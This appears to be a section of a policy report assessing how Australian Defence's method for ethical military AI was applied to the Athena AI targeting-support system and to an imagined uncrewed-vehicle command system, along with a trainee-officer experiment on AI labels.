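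Defence does add new plans to its templates when it wants them. The June 2026 revision for major equipment replaced the human engineering plan with one on human system integration, and extended the cyber security requirements to cloud computing. It also allowed Defence to refuse a contractor's document for failing to meet the approval criteria in a data item description. The LEAPP draft has no approval criteria, so Defence would need to write some before it could refuse a poor plan under this rule.

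The public templates cannot show whether any contractor has written a LEAPP. Project offices adapt the templates, and some official descriptions include instructions for drafters to add material for a particular project. An office could therefore have put the LEAPP into a single contract without it appearing in the public templates.

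## What happened when the tools were tried?

Two published case studies describe attempts to use the Method, one on an existing product, the targeting-support system Athena AI, and the other on a command system that nobody had yet built. Researchers at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Canberra have separately tested the narrower question of whether on-screen labels like Athena AI's change viewers' decisions.

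### Athena AI: from scenarios to a risk matrix

Athena AI looks for people and objects that an attacker must not target. It alerts the operator when it finds protected symbols, non-combatants, or signs of surrender or injury. A human decides whether to attack. A small Australian company developed the system with Trusted Autonomous Systems, the research centre that had co-sponsored the Canberra workshop.

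Roberson and colleagues give the example of an attack on a vehicle driving through a town. Whoever decides on the attack must consider where the weapon will hit, what it will do to the vehicle and what damage it may cause nearby. The answers change as the vehicle moves. The developers wanted to reduce this mental load and help operators comply with the law.

The developers started with scenarios from a former military legal officer, in which someone had to make a difficult decision on limited intelligence. Academics, defence scientists and people from industry reviewed the scenarios. The developers then used them to plan the user interface and work out which legal rules the software had to apply.

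Next, the team held workshops with moral philosophers, ethicists, lawyers and human factors experts. They discussed how AI could support international humanitarian law and the rules of engagement (a military's own instructions on when its members may use force), then how to express this in code. They produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework and a plan for building it into the system. The team reviews the framework every six months, taking into account the neural networks' performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons review experts.

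The team used the Data Ethics Canvas, a worksheet from the Open Data Institute, for questions about data. Engineers, other staff and military personnel considered how they would collect data, find bias and trace a model's training data to its source. They also asked what would happen if the system mislabelled something.

The team used an ethical risk matrix to keep track of risks, many of which it had found by other means, and reviewed the matrix at every milestone and at intervals in between. Another company that copied only the matrix would have a good place to record ethical problems but would still need a way to find them.

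### What changed in Athena AI?

Roberson and colleagues report results under each of the Method's five facets. The most concrete results are about traceability. Developers can trace every neural network to its training data and settings, and to its results on footage it had not seen. Operators can see the AI's confidence level and the estimated probability of blast damage. Under responsibility, the team concluded that operators and commanders need training to interpret confidence ratings and to know when to cross-check the AI's output.

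These are sensible features, but the article contains no measurements of their effect. It does not report how often Athena AI misses a person who is surrendering or wrongly marks a lawful target as protected. It also does not compare operators with and without the system, or this project with a similar one that did not use the Method. Roberson and colleagues do not publish the matrix or link any of its entries to a specific design change. They write that the project created "a genuine ethics-focused culture" and that its reputation brought business growth. Both claims may be true, but a good reputation is not evidence of fewer mistaken attacks.

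The project is also hard to treat as a trial of the Method, because work on Athena AI began in 2018 and the legal and ethical workshops took place in 2019, well before Defence released the Method. The matrix suited Athena AI partly because the Method drew on lessons from the project. A company that started from the published instructions might find the matrix much harder to use.

The authors were also close to the work. Stephen Bornstein runs the company, and Jason Scholz and Kate Devitt co-wrote the Method. Four of the six authors, including Scholz and Devitt, worked at Trusted Autonomous Systems, which had helped to design the system's legal and ethical support. Roberson and colleagues call their article "reflective", and it is useful as an insiders' account of how a small company organised its ethical work, but it is not an independent test.

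### Did anyone test Athena AI independently?

In 2022, Roberson and colleagues announced that a DSTG team would independently evaluate Athena AI's performance, with a focus on human factors. They also announced that researchers at the University of the Sunshine Coast would use the Method and Australia's military ethics doctrine to develop measures for evaluating such systems.

The company later listed independent reviews by DSTG's human factors staff and by Deakin University under "quality accreditations and awards" in a fact sheet (Athena AI, 2023). The fact sheet gives no results, and neither review appears to be public. DSTG was also less independent than an outside laboratory, because it had co-sponsored the Method and its Weapons Division was, according to the fact sheet, a key customer.

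The Sunshine Coast research may have led to a book chapter by Salmon and King in *A framework of human factors methods*. They propose ways to assess the safety, ethics and usability of military AI throughout its life, and recommend starting the assessment early. An evaluator could use their framework to plan a study of a system like Athena AI.

The UNSW researchers came closer to an independent test. In 2023 they ran a pilot study with the actual Athena AI product and trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. According to the news report *Gunning for an edge* (McLaughlin, 2023), participants worked through recorded scenarios without AI on one day and with it the next. The pilot suggested that the AI had some influence on moral decisions, but practice could have affected the second day's results.

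The same researchers therefore designed a more careful experiment, which *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. In 2024, 81 trainee officers each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in the role of a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each clip a stranger appeared with a weapon or a harmless object (a camera or phone). Participants could shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

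Some clips had correct labels on the screen, some had incorrect ones and some had none. The researchers made the labels themselves. They meant the labels to mimic Athena AI's, according to *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter account of the experiment by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues.

The first 54 participants saw clear footage, and the labels made no significant difference to their decisions. The researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they blurred and darkened the clips for another 27 participants. The labels again had no significant effect.

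The object in the stranger's hands mattered much more. In one set of clear clips, when the labels were incorrect, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% if a person in military clothing held a rifle, but 32% if the same kind of person held an unusually shaped camera. By that estimate, about two in three participants would have shot someone who was holding a camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues concluded that participants tended to hesitate before shooting, but that is hard to reconcile with this estimate. A correct label ought to prevent this kind of mistake, but correct labels did not detectably help.

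Several explanations are possible. Dobos and colleagues point out that the briefing warned participants the labels might be wrong, which could have led them to ignore the labels altogether. Many participants also said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake, and some felt no urgency. They might have relied on the labels more under greater time pressure or in a more confusing scene. The second round was also small, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

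The experiment did not test the Athena AI software or any of the Method's three tools, and the clips varied weapons, clothing and gender rather than signs of surrender or injury, which are much of what Athena AI looks for. But its result is still awkward for the case study, because Athena AI can protect a civilian only if the operator heeds its warning, and a developer could complete every row of a risk matrix without finding out whether operators do. The Army funded the research, and nobody who wrote the Method or the Athena AI article helped write it up.

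### A command system that did not exist

Gaetjens and colleagues describe their study, dated July 2021, as the "first formal application" of the Method. Dianna Gaetjens, on secondment to DSTG from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, had about eight weeks for the work and no other staff assigned. The secondment ended two days before Defence released the Method to the public.

The study looks at a system that would let one person direct many uncrewed vehicles in the field. The system is modelled on Allied IMPACT, a research system from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. In a 2018 exercise, one operator used Allied IMPACT to manage 17 vehicles. Each vehicle usually needs a team of about four, so the operator did work that might otherwise take 68 people.

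The operator of Allied IMPACT chooses a task, called a "play", such as "search an area", and the system suggests a vehicle and a plan. Other modules check plans against policies, such as those on the use of airspace, and take the operator through nine steps before a weapon is released. The developers built Allied IMPACT only for research, so Gaetjens and colleagues imagined a later version for military operations. This version included software that would estimate the operator's mental workload from voice and eye movements, and take over some tasks when the workload was high.

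They adapted the checklist to suit this imagined system. To describe the military context and the decisions involved, Gaetjens read documents, interviewed experts and watched a demonstration of Allied IMPACT. The study covers all 20 of the Method's topics in turn and draws on difficulties that operators had reported in 2018. There was no finished system to verify or validate, so they could not yet complete the last item on the checklist.

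### The biased voice data

Gaetjens and colleagues turned the most serious risks into seven scenarios. In one, Defence uses the voice-analysis software to help decide who is suited to operating the command system. A university has built the software's training data for Defence, partly from large public collections of recordings. After several years, personnel staff notice that women, people from ethnic minorities and people whose first language is not English seem to do unusually badly in training. The software has rated them less able to handle a high workload, and Defence has mostly given them other jobs.

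An investigation finds that most of the recordings came from white men who spoke English as their first language, so the software was much less accurate for everyone else. Some of the people who missed out sue Defence for discrimination.

A team that thought only about weapons could overlook the ethical risk in this scenario, because nobody fires at anyone and the vehicles may work perfectly. The scenario also shows a gap in the Method's list of topics. Gaetjens and colleagues classify the problem under "safety" and "data subjects", but suggest the Method could have a topic or facet for data as a whole, from its collection to its use.

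In another scenario, a ground vehicle enters a building and finds toys and children's books, and the system classifies the occupants as probably children. Soldiers outside think the occupants are enemy fighters but are not sure. The system gives no confidence rating, and the commander trusts its classification and orders the use of tear gas. The occupants turn out to be fighters, and soldiers are hurt in the clash that follows. A confidence rating might have prompted the commander to ask for more information, although it could also have been misleadingly high.

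The topics also raised questions about blame. If the system offers an operator only a few plays and none is suitable, it may be unfair to hold the operator responsible for a poor result. The same is true if the software rates the operator as overloaded and hides information that later proves vital. Gaetjens and colleagues advise developers to consider whether a slower or less accurate algorithm might sometimes support human judgement better.

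Nobody tested the scenarios as part of the study. Gaetjens and colleagues suggest that Defence could use some of them to train operators, but there is no evidence yet that this would improve decisions. A skilled analyst might have thought of the same risks without the Method. Researchers could check this by giving one team the 20 topics and another team no topics, then comparing the risks each team found.

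### How Gaetjens and colleagues would change the Method

They found the Method "comprehensive and effective" and praised its flexibility. They had expected the scenarios to show which facets were most relevant, but the scenarios raised problems that spanned multiple topics. They therefore considered every topic, which revealed more risks and improved the scenarios.

They also found the Method difficult to apply in places, and proposed four main changes.

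The first is a rating for each topic, so that a team with little time can concentrate on what matters most for its system:

- 1 means that the topic is irrelevant or the risk is minimal.
- 2 means a medium risk.
- 3 means a significant risk that the team must address before deployment.

The top rating has a practical consequence, unlike "high" in the risk matrix. But a team would have to rate the topics before studying them closely, and Gaetjens and colleagues discovered some of their risks only by working through the full list. A team could therefore miss a serious problem by rating a topic 1 too early. It would be safer to treat the first ratings as provisional and recheck them once the team has written some scenarios.

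They also wanted a glossary, because the Method does not define "ethical risk" clearly enough for their purposes and uses some familiar words in unusual ways. For instance, its "accountability" topic is mainly about keeping records of decisions made with AI, though many readers would expect it to cover who has to answer for those decisions.

The third proposal is a separate guidebook for each of the three tools, with an example for every step. Finally, Gaetjens and colleagues suggest linking the topics more firmly to the tools by summarising each topic in three or four questions, which a team could use to complete the checklist. With 20 topics, this would add up to 60 to 80 questions. The checklist would be much more specific but also much longer, so the team would probably need the ratings to decide which questions to skip.

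### What they recommended to Defence

Gaetjens and colleagues thought that some of the risks would affect most military AI and that individual projects could not manage them alone. They made three recommendations to Defence as a whole.

Defence should develop a framework that clarifies when operators and commanders are accountable for decisions made by or with AI. It should consider what is fair, including how much a person needs to know about a recommendation before taking responsibility for approving it, and whether engineers should share that responsibility.

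Defence should also review its education and training. Operators and commanders need to know how an AI system reaches its recommendations and when to trust them. Developers need to know what their military colleagues will be held responsible for, so they can design systems that make that responsibility reasonable.

Finally, Defence should have a policy on collecting and using data for AI. It would cover matters such as buying data from outside, labelling it and sharing it with allies. It would also cover whether Defence can reuse an operator's performance data when considering them for promotion.

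These recommendations follow from the scenarios, but Gaetjens and colleagues acknowledged that Defence might already have some of the necessary policies. They did not have time to check thoroughly.

This study was no more independent of the Method than the Athena AI article was. Devitt was the Method's lead author, and both Devitt and Christopher Shanahan were among the six experts consulted for the study they co-wrote. But readers can learn more about the Method from this study than from the article, because they can follow the analysis topic by topic and see where it had difficulties.

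No later published trial of the three tools appears to exist. The two case studies used different tools:

| Tool | Athena AI | Imagined tactical command system |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | No completed checklist reported | Used in part, with changes |
| Risk matrix | Used and reviewed at milestones | Not used |
| LEAPP | None reported | Not used |
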